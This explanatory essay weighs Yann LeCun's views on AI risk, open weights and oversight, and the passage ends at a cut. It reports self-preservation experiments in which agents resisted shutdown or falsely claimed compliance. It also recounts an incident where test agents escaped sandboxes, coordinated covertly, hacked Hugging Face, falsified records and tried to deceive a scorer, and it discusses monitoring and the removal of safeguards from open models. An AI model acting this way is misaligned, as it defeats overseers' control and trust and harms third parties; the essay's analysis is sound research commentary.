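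Critics say such experiments prompt the behavior they find. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in London that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server, and that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine compared his account with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI models. Apollo's researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They had also given it a fictional company email that announced the replacement and explained how it could copy itself. Hinton told the magazine he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4.

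*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a 2025 test of 16 models. In the test's scenarios, a model could preserve its goal only by taking a harmful action, so the models may have been solving a puzzle rather than trying to survive. The review rates the overall evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive.

This criticism counts strongly against Hinton's claim that chatbots want to survive as people do, but less against Russell's argument. A model ordered to pursue one goal above everything else is much like Russell's coffee robot, and the chatbot in Apollo's test did roughly what he predicted. LeCun could answer that nobody should give a machine such orders. The practical question would then be how models behave under ordinary instructions.

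*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this by giving ten models seven realistic computer tasks. Each task had an approved method and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one task, an agent had to preserve the results of a long computation before a cost-control system ended it. The agent could save its work and ask for more time, or tamper with the controls. The researchers ran eight versions of every task three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs.

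The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these, and the other eight models averaged about 2%. These figures overstate how often the models broke rules to survive, because some shortcuts involved resources, such as moving another team's credits, and the rules allowed the shortcut in two of the eight versions.

When the researchers blocked the approved method and left only the shortcut, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points from the standard version. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The coffee robot, by contrast, disables its switch if the task becomes valuable enough to outweigh the penalty. The models seem to have treated the rules less as something to weigh against the task's value and more as a limit, which some of them broke when they had no other way to finish.

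Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates in November 2026, when they asked agents to make decisions about themselves. In their 142 scenarios, a simulated user made requests such as asking an agent to accept a shutdown, hand its work to a replacement or report its own mistake. They counted it as self-preservation if the agent tried to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. This happened in 26.4% of runs across 15 models, and in 70% of those cases the user did not get the result they needed. Agents resisted most often, at a rate of 69%, when asked to give up access or computing power.

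In 43% of the self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to cooperate in conversation, but the record of its actions showed that it never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken. This is a problem for Thorstad's argument, because a model that gives the right moral answer may still not act on it.

The scenarios deliberately put pressure on the agents, for example by making deletion permanent or leaving nobody to review what they did. When Zhang and colleagues replaced deletion with a restriction, the share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the user's desired result fell from 24% to 12%. Their definition is also so broad that it can count an agent as delaying if it hands a decision back to the user, which many users would welcome. The 26.4% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents resist people in everyday use, and it isn't directly comparable with the 5.1%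 in *Instrumental Choices*.

Models also differed greatly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed self-preservation in 64% of runs, and its newer Gemini 4 Argon in 4%. If that difference holds outside the test, developers can remove most of this behavior without a new kind of architecture. That would support LeCun's view that engineers can correct such faults, but not his view that language models are uncontrollable. The newer model's rate might also be lower because it was better at recognizing a test.

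LeCun and Zador argued that AI would lack a survival instinct because it did not evolve. Nobody hardwired one into these models, but language models learn from the writing of people who did evolve. That writing is full of characters who will do almost anything to stay alive, and a model can learn to imitate them without any engineer intending it. In the *SurvAIval* tests, agents sometimes cited their own fate to justify their actions and sometimes cited their task. Making the consequences for the agent milder was the only change that reduced appeals to its own fate, while four other changes reduced appeals to the task. An agent's stated reasons may not be what caused its behavior. But for someone trying to switch it off, it makes little difference whether the agent worked out that survival would help with its task or imitated a frightened character.

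## Would people notice and correct dangerous AI in time?

LeCun expected engineers to find bad behavior while machines were still too weak to do much harm, and to correct it before building stronger ones. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, he argued that human-level AI would arrive gradually, so early mistakes would be small, and that new ideas would spread quickly, so no company or country would get far ahead. He also argued that if one machine went wrong, better-behaved machines would stop it, and that people's own AI assistants would keep manipulative ones away from them.

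Most of these claims are about technology, but the argument also depends on people recognizing an early mistake as a warning and being willing to stop work and fix it.

### Slow progress and fast copying

LeCun told Fridman that each of the abilities machines still lack will take a long time to build, and that getting them to work together will take longer. He added that people had been telling him for 12 to 15 years that AGI was imminent, and that they had always been wrong.

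The forum post *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* asks for more detail on why he ruled out a machine that rapidly improves itself. That's a fair request, because his estimate assumes that research will continue at roughly human speed. AI systems that wrote most of the software and tested many of the ideas could shorten the wait without any single breakthrough.

AI progress so far has been gradual, but it has not followed the order LeCun described. He expected machines as smart as a cat first, then smarter ones. Language models learned to prove theorems, write software and break into computers before any machine understood the physical world as well as a cat does. Anyone who expected cat-level AI to be the first warning would have missed the danger from models that can hack.

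To show how quickly advances are copied, LeCun cited AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. He said others reproduced it within three months without detailed information. Once people know that something is possible, they have a reason to invest in it, and employees who change jobs take ideas with them.

How much a three-month lead matters depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the length of task an agent can complete doubles every seven months, as METR found in 2025. The leader's agents can then handle tasks longer than its rivals' by a factor of:

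2^(3/7) ≈ 1.35

If the length doubled every month, the factor would be 2³ = 8. Fast copying therefore keeps rivals close only if progress stays fairly slow. Copying also spreads dangerous abilities, because if a careful company builds a machine that needs strong guardrails, less careful ones may have something similar within months.

### How jet engines became safe

LeCun's favorite comparison for AI is the turbojet. He told Fridman that engineers had no general theory of turbojet safety and took decades to refine the design. He said that neither General Electric nor the French manufacturer Snecma had a separate group for turbojet safety, because a better engine is also a safer one. He said that AI, likewise, does not need "specific provisions" to make it safe.

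LeCun is right that safety is part of good engine design, but engine makers do not decide by themselves when an engine is safe enough. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of engine before airlines can use it. Its rules require the manufacturer to break off a fan blade at full speed and show that the engine contains the damage. The manufacturer must also test how the engine handles bird strikes, and show that the most dangerous failures should happen no more than about once in ten million running hours.

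LeCun marveled that people can fly halfway around the world on two engines. Regulators also played a part in that. For decades the FAA kept most twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, then began to relax the limit in 1985 as engines became more reliable.

The two companies LeCun named also provide an example of how correction works in practice. In August 2016 a fan blade broke in an engine made by their joint venture during a Southwest Airlines flight, but nobody was hurt. Twenty months later a blade broke in another engine of the same model, debris smashed a window, and a passenger died. Within days the FAA ordered airlines to inspect older blades. Engineers did learn from failure, as LeCun says, but the first warning was not enough, and an outside authority had to make the inspections compulsory.

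By October 2026 LeCun had moved a little closer to this view. According to 박, LeCun said at the event in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jets if people set proper safety standards. In 2024 he had said that AI needed no specific provisions, which would surely include safety standards.

*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* says the analogy fails in several ways but does not list them. One important difference is that an engine behaves the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it, while an AI model may behave better when it recognizes a test, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail experiment. Engineers also learned from plane crashes because each crash left almost everyone else alive to investigate it. LeCun's comparison assumes that AI failures will be similarly limited, which his critics dispute.

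### The Munk Debate

LeCun had already used the turbojet comparison in June 2023, at a public debate in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion before a sold-out hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had helped lead a call for a pause in AI development, supported it.

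Just before the debate, The Hub, a Canadian news site, interviewed all four speakers. LeCun said his main point would be that AI safety is "just another engineering problem". Early systems would run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where engineers could switch them off, and would become smarter step by step. If people could not make such machines safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it".

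LeCun cited nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered spacecraft, as precedents, and said people had given them up because they were too dangerous. But Orion would have flown by setting off nuclear bombs behind it, and a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, so its engineers did not simply decide to stop. The example supports his claim that people sometimes give up a dangerous technology, but it also suggests that they may need binding rules to do so.

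Tegmark told The Hub that commercial pressure had already overcome this kind of restraint. Researchers had long advised against connecting powerful AI to the internet or teaching it to write code, he said, and companies had done both. He preferred the example of medicine, where a company has to convince a regulator that a drug is safe before selling it. Bengio worried most that once powerful AI was easily available, somebody would give it harmful instructions, deliberately or through misunderstanding. He thought work on the problem should begin even if superhuman AI was 20 years away, because decades had not been enough to do much about climate change.

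*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), a summary by a self-declared biased supporter of the motion, says that its two opponents, LeCun and Mitchell, disagreed about whether superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future. LeCun accepted that it was, so his case depended on people not building dangerous machines, whereas Mitchell could argue that machines would stay weak. LeCun compared the risk of extinction from AI to that from an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. An estimate that low requires great confidence in the people building AI, as well as in the technology.

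Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed, so the organizers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt first reported 61% to 39%, but a commenter on the same post later gave the organizers' final count as 64% to 36%. LeCun and Mitchell won because their side had gained support. Munk Debates (2023) says 3% of the audience changed their opinions, while Global Nerdy gives the gain as 4%, probably because of rounding. The shift is too small to mean much, since the people who answered the email may not have been typical of the audience.

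### The attack on Hugging Face

Three years later, OpenAI accidentally tested LeCun's idea of a sandbox. The company was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers. It ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some may have had no solution.

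Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. They used a shared software store as a message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They broke in to look for clues about how OpenAI's test was scored.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Among those already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help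 their "peers".

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening. The dates below come from OpenAI's own account, Wijk and colleagues, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for other agents in the software store | – |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw examples of both kinds of behavior |
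| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the store, then set up a new message board | Security staff rebuilt the store, and testing resumed |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed passwords and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research network | OpenAI investigated, began stopping the tests and linked its agents to the attack |

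The agents sent their first message 68 days before the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop them. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen an agent using one in May. As LeCun predicted, people noticed the early mistakes, but the warning did not reach the people who could act on it.

Chance may also have helped to end the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down unexpectedly, but do not know what it was.

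### What LeCun's answer explains

*‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Fortune interview in which LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents and considered them "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes and said many AI labs lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

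Much of the evidence supports him, since better engineering could probably have prevented the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had already built monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. When it later repeated the test, it found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the agents' tendency to attack computer infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

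People also responded much as LeCun had predicted. OpenAI locked away the main model involved and paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It now tells staff to pause an activity after the most serious kind of alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But these are specific safety provisions, which he had told Fridman AI would not need.

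His claim that the agents did exactly as asked is harder to defend. They were told to use one particular flaw and that any other approach would fail. They pursued OpenAI's goal of passing the test but ignored the limits that came with it. OpenAI also found that models had sometimes been rewarded for cheating during training. LeCun may be right if he means that the agents did what their training had encouraged. But in that case, better sandboxes would contain the behavior without removing its cause.

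The agents also wrongly believed that a scorer would read the record of their work to check that they had used the right method, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, so they had no need to attack another company. To predict what such a machine will do, engineers need to know both its incentives and what it believes about them.

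Calling an accident preventable doesn't show that people will prevent the next one. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. In 2023, LeCun expected sandboxes to keep early machines safe while engineers learned to control them. He now says that several of the world's richest AI companies could not build a secure sandbox. If he is right, that part of his argument is weaker than it seemed.

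The investigation also fell short of a plane crash investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, a government agency independent of the FAA, can demand evidence and publishes its own findings. Wijk and colleagues agreed on their questions with OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine how the behavior arose in training or whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to investigate both after such incidents.

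Nobody died in the attack, and the agents often got in one another's way, so it is weak evidence that AI could cause human extinction. It is better evidence about how OpenAI, a leading company, handles early warnings, and OpenAI says it should have acted sooner.

### Using AI to police AI

LeCun expects "smart AI police" to deal with "rogue AI". He told The Hub that social media companies already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. He added that good people outnumber bad ones and are better funded, so they will have more powerful systems.

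The Hugging Face case gives this idea some support. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join in, and a few acted to stop others from transferring private data, but they did not stop the attack.

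The attack also didn't fit LeCun's division of people into good and bad. OpenAI did not intend to harm Hugging Face, but its agents did most of the damage with a model it had never released, so Hugging Face had to defend itself without access to that model. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that the agents gained administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. An AI guard would have to detect and respond to an attack within hours, even if its makers had better technology overall.

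The investigation showed both how useful AI police could be and why people cannot simply trust them. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records to examine, many of them millions of tokens long, and could not have covered so much material in the time without GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that did most of the reading. But the model made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agent it was investigating. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the model did not make clear that this was deceptive.

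GPT-5.6 Sol was also a suspect, since it had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. The records were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of them, though the only falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious tests.

Using many AI guards helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each guard misses 10% of attacks. If five guards make independent mistakes, the chance that they all miss the same attack is:

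0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 0.001%

If the guards are five copies of the same model with the same blind spot, it could still be 10%. LeCun wants many groups to build AI, which should make the guards more varied. But he also says that successful designs spread through the industry within months, and copied designs may share weaknesses.

### Persuasion and the personal assistant

When Fridman raised the idea of a machine that could persuade people of anything, LeCun said personal AI assistants would screen it out like spam. He imagined Vladimir Putin using such a machine to influence American voters, and said each voter's assistant would be at least as smart as it.

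Language models can already change people's opinions in conversation. This is far from being able to convince any person of any claim, but it makes Fridman's question worth taking seriously.

The assistant itself might also manipulate its user. For example, it could quietly argue against the user's opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Screening messages from outside would not help, because the manipulation would come from the program that does the screening.

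LeCun's comparison with spam also works poorly for open argument. People generally agree that an advertisement for fake medicine is spam, but they may want to hear a good political argument, even from a machine. If an assistant blocked every persuasive message, it would block honest ones too, but it would offer little protection if it let them through.

The filter would also give the assistant great influence. LeCun told Fridman that it would work so well that people would never see what it removed. They would then have no easy way of knowing if it started to remove things they needed to hear. The danger of everyone depending on the same few assistants was one of LeCun's main reasons for wanting many different groups to build them.

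## Why did he fear closed AI more than open AI?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, LeCun called the concentration of power in closed AI systems "a much bigger danger than everything else". A closed model runs only on servers its owner controls, so the owner decides who may use it and how it behaves. LeCun wanted companies to release open-weight models instead. He thought people who wanted to keep models closed for safety were making the greater danger more likely.

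### Who decides what an assistant says

LeCun expected AI assistants to handle almost everything people do online. They would replace search engines, and smart glasses like Meta's would let people ask about a monument or translate a menu. Whoever trained the assistants would greatly influence what their users knew. He told Fridman that societies could not leave this to a handful of companies on the American West Coast, however good their intentions.

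Google's Gemini had recently produced pictures of Black soldiers in Nazi uniform, apparently because engineers had overcorrected for bias in its training data. Fridman suspected the influence of left-leaning staff, but LeCun blamed the market. A large company cannot risk offending many customers, he said, and whichever way it adjusts its product, somebody will find the result biased. Democracies deal with bias in the press by having many newspapers, and he wanted many AI assistants for the same reason.

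Few organizations can afford to train a large model from scratch, but if somebody releases a good one, others can fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own material) for far less money. LeCun gave Fridman examples from three countries. He said the French government would not accept three American companies controlling its citizens' "digital diet". In India, a founder of the software company Infosys was paying for a version of Llama 2 that would speak all 22 official languages. In Senegal, which has few doctors, people needed medical information in local languages, and a former FAIR scientist, Moustapha Cissé, was trying to build models that could provide it.

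The Indian and Senegalese projects show a clear benefit of open weights, though they concern neglected languages more than control of opinion. The French worry became more concrete in June 2026, when the United States blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that LeCun compared this to banning the printing press. Neither a company nor a government can cut people off from a model they have already downloaded.

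But Meta is also a West Coast company, and in December 2024 LeCun told Swisher that 600 million people were using its assistant, Meta AI. Llama's open weights gave those people no say over what Meta AI told them. Open weights make many assistants possible, but people may still choose the few that come with their phone or social network.

Fridman also wondered whether voters on the left and right would each pick their own model and grow further apart. LeCun replied that there would have to be limits, as there are on free speech, and proposed his minimum set of guardrails. Those guardrails would do little to keep each group from hearing only what it already believes.

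### How safety rules could create the danger

LeCun feared a future in which a few closed systems control everything, and in his On With Kara Swisher interview he argued that safety rules could lead to it. If governments regulate AI research as intrinsically dangerous, he said, releasing a model becomes too risky for any company. He accepted rules about products, such as a ban on mass facial recognition in public places.

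He gave a similar reason for signing an open letter that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent to President Biden in November 2023. The letter responded to an executive order Biden had just issued, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, told the Press Herald that such reporting would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. *Open Source AI* (McNamara, 2023), a summary by another signatory, adds that the order's definitions were too broad and that open models are easier to inspect for flaws.

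LeCun told Swisher that the order would have required a license, or some kind of authorization, to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ calculations. The actual threshold was 10²⁶, and developers above it had to file reports but did not need permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The letter was also wrong to claim that recent advances had solved the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions, as Casado later admitted.

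By 2026 LeCun's main target was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026), LeCun wrote in November that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers so that governments would ban open models and leave him in control. In a July statement for Anthropic, Amodei had denied wanting a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

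Amodei has a commercial interest in the outcome because Anthropic sells access to closed models. That July, dozens of companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed, though they also depend on closed models, and that Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory to decline.

LeCun was wrong to say that Amodei wanted a ban, but mandatory tests could still favor closed models. If a model is safe only because it refuses dangerous requests, a regulator might approve a closed version but reject an open one, because users could remove the refusals. The effect on competition would depend on how many models were dangerous without their safeguards.

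### Biological and chemical weapons

LeCun told Fridman that language models do not help people build biological or chemical weapons if they already have a search engine and a library. He added that building a weapon is harder than getting the instructions. Even with precise instructions and 50 experienced engineers, he said, a company will blow up a dozen rocket engines before one works, and weapons require the same kind of practical skill.

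He also claimed that not even countries had used biological weapons, because they could not protect their own people from them. But Japan used them in China during the Second World War. Among smaller groups, the cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon, which supports LeCun. However, it did make the nerve gas sarin, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

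LeCun did not name the studies he had in mind, but two from January 2024 fit his description. RAND, an American research institute, asked teams to plan a biological attack, some using the internet alone and others also using a language model. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. OpenAI gave 100 biology experts and students research tasks related to biological threats. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts who could use GPT-4 as well as the internet scored 0.88 points higher than experts with the internet alone, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

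Later that year the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It looked for marginal risk, the risk a released model adds beyond what people could already do without it. It also advised the government to keep the option of restricting future models.

Models then became much better at practical biology. In April 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and its partners published a test of how well people and models solve problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own fields. The next month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July.

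The best test of LeCun's point about laboratory work supports him. In February 2026 the research group Active Site published a trial in which 153 novices tried the main laboratory steps needed to build a virus. Of those who could use language models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain the differences. The trial is weaker evidence about trained biologists, or about the stronger models of late 2026.

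The difficulty of laboratory work doesn't make a better plan harmless. In a simple model:

chance of success = chance of a workable plan × chance of carrying it out

If a language model raises the first number from 20% to 40%, and the second is 1%, the chance of success is still small, but it doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. If the model can also help when experiments go wrong, the second number rises too.

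In June 2026 Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a letter to American lawmakers warning that "knowledge barriers" to biological weapons may "meaningfully erode", according to Gizmodo. techyes' *Ai biological weapons open letter congress* reports that the signatories wanted companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening fits LeCun's view that the physical work is the bottleneck, and it would apply whichever model a buyer had used.

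That month, LeCun repeated at the United Nations that language models almost never give people information they could not find in a textbook or library. He said the models only make access faster and wider. But he also compared wider access to knowledge with the printing press, which he credits with making the Enlightenment possible. If faster access can change a society that much, he cannot assume it makes no difference to someone planning an attack.

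### Weights that nobody can recall

Amodei made the main objection to open weights before a Senate committee in July 2023. 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) quotes him as saying that a company can monitor a model it controls, withdraw a user's access and change the model's behavior, but can do none of this after an uncontrolled release. Users can also fine-tune the released model until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

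LeCun agrees that the right prompt can get around a language model's safeguards. Closed models have this weakness too, but their owners can fix it for everyone once they discover it.

He gave Swisher several reasons not to worry about open models. More people examine them, he said, and Meta tested Llama before release and let hackers at the security conference DEF CON attack it. He said he knew of nothing really bad that anyone had done with Meta's models in almost two years. When Swisher mentioned that Chinese researchers had built a military model on an old version of Llama, he replied that they could have used one of the excellent Chinese models instead.

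He also recalled that in 2019 OpenAI considered GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, which he mocked at the time. According to 凤凰网, researchers at Cornell University found that text from the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, while an already public version half the size scored 6.72. OpenAI's caution about the full version seems to have been unnecessary, but a good record with weak models is little evidence that stronger ones are safe to release. The reply about Chinese models is also limited, because although holding back a model achieves little when others just as good are available, the first release of a much more capable one gives people something new.

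Developers have found ways to reduce the risk before release. In 2025 OpenAI trained a copy of its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology, and released the original after finding that the copy added little to what other open models could do. The same year, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations removed dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material, though it could use such information when someone put it in the prompt. These results support LeCun's view that engineers can make open models safer, at least against some threats.

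The benefits of letting people change a model are also hard to separate from the risks. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions about subjects that China censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. LeCun wants open weights to let people remove political censorship, but people can use similar methods to remove a model's refusal to help with weapons.

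LeCun addressed hacking separately at the United Nations, where he said that a system able to find weaknesses can also help people fix their own. But defenders still have to install each fix before someone exploits the flaw, so better tools do not guarantee protection.

### What Meta gained

Fridman asked how Meta could make money by giving away something so expensive. LeCun replied that Meta earns its revenue from advertising and business customers. For example, a pizzeria might pay for an assistant that takes orders through WhatsApp. Meta had to build the model for such services anyway and already had billions of users to offer them to, so sharing the model did it little harm. Outside developers would also improve Llama, and Meta could buy the applications its customers found useful.

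A free model could also weaken rivals that sell access to theirs. Swisher told LeCun that competitors saw openness as Meta's way of catching up. LeCun answered that nearly the whole industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic, builds its models with PyTorch, free software that Meta originally developed. Meta's openness therefore began before it was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, but that doesn't rule out a competitive motive for Llama. Zuckerberg approved the release of Llama 2 after months of internal debate, and the model's license required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission to use it.

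Meta's interest is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. People with no stake in Llama have made a similar case. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* alongside LeCun. LeCun has also kept making the case since leaving Meta.

### A model built by many countries

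LeCun gave his United Nations speech in New York on 23 June 2026, as the keynote of a day on open-source AI (Richardson, 2026, *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*). By then he was warning about a handful of companies in China as well as on the American West Coast. Axios noted the following month that Chinese companies also dominated open-weight models. A country that avoided American closed models would therefore often have to build on a Chinese model.

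His alternative is Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes open-source AI. Each participating country or institution would train a shared model on its own cultural material, using its own computers if it had them. It would send the others the updated weights but not the material itself. Anyone could then fine-tune the finished model. The project held its first workshop in Paris in May 2026, with participants from Europe, India, Japan and elsewhere.

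When LeCun described this idea to Swisher in 2024, she asked who would run the global system. He answered by asking who writes Linux, the free operating system that many companies and volunteers maintain together. Linux is an encouraging precedent for sharing the work, but someone would still have to decide how much weight each country's culture gets in the model, and fine-tuning may not fully undo those choices. The participants would also have to agree before release on whether to leave out dangerous biology, since they could not recall the model afterwards.

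## How much say did he have in Meta's AI decisions?

LeCun influenced some large decisions at Meta by persuading Mark Zuckerberg. According to Digital Watch, he told Thompson in July 2025 that he did not run any organization, and that he had the best job in the company because he had "nobody reporting to me". Listeners could easily assume that he set the company's policy, because he argued for open models while Meta was releasing them. When Fridman told him "you're at the head of Meta AI" on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, LeCun did not correct him.

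### Who ran AI research and Llama

LeCun stopped managing FAIR by January 2018, when Facebook announced it had hired Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive, for the new post of vice president of AI. Quartz reported that Pesenti would take over daily operations and become LeCun's boss, while LeCun kept control of research direction. BloombergQuint's *Facebook Names Former IBM Watson Executive as Head of AI Group* quotes a company spokesman saying LeCun would still "set the scientific agenda for the group".

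LeCun seems to have welcomed the change. He told Quartz he was "quite happy" to hand over management of more than a hundred researchers. Eight years later he told MIT Technology Review, "I kind of hated being a director", according to 1001rss' *Meta's former chief scientist Yann LeCun says he hated being a manager*.

Meta reorganized its AI teams several times after that:

| From | Who managed FAIR | Who ran the generative AI group | LeCun's boss |
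|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Jérôme Pesenti | – | Pesenti |
| June 2022 | Joelle Pineau and Antoine Bordes, with Pineau as director from 2023 | Ahmad Al-Dahle, from 2023 | Unclear, but FAIR came under Michael Abrash, head of research at Reality Labs |
| January 2024 | Pineau, until May 2025 | Al-Dahle | Chris Cox, chief product officer |

In 2022 Meta named LeCun as one of FAIR's three leaders, alongside Pineau and Bordes. According to TechLife's *Meta AI's Strategic Transformation*, he said the other two managed the work while he helped with strategy. A new group of AI leads from across the company reported to Pineau, according to Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022).

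After Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, Zuckerberg set up the generative AI group to get the technology into Meta's apps quickly. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that LeCun, Pineau and Al-Dahle all answered to Cox from 2024. So when Fridman called LeCun the head of Meta AI, Pineau was running the research laboratory and Al-Dahle was running the generative AI group. According to *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025), LeCun stayed under Cox until the 2025 reorganization, when Alexandr Wang became his boss.

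Llama began at FAIR. LeCun told Thompson that 13 people built the first version, 12 of them in Paris, and that Llama 2 needed a much larger team in several cities. Capital Brief reported that just before the June 2025 reorganization, an "AGI foundations" group under Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel worked on generative AI, alongside FAIR and a separate AI products group.

### A conversation in the lunch line

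Zuckerberg listened to LeCun, an advantage that a list of managers does not show. The New York Times (2023) reports that on a visit to Meta's headquarters about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, LeCun told Zuckerberg that Meta should match OpenAI's technology and develop an assistant that could do things for people on the internet. He warned that websites like Facebook and Instagram could become extinct. That evening Zuckerberg told him, "I think you're right."

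FAIR's researchers in Paris had a language model almost ready, and GZERO Media credits LeCun with proposing to release it openly. Meta's legal and policy teams objected. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Zuckerberg that an open release could attract regulators already watching the company closely.

Zuckerberg chose to release the model, now called LLaMA, but only to researchers who applied for access, and without a commercial license. LeCun had helped win a quick release, but not the open one he wanted. When people asked on X why Meta was being so cautious, he replied that the last time it had made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face". He was referring to Galactica, a FAIR model for scientific writing that had cited nonexistent papers. Meta had withdrawn the public demo after three days.

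Somebody soon leaked the full LLaMA model online, which settled the question of access for that version but not for the next one.

### The decision to open Llama 2

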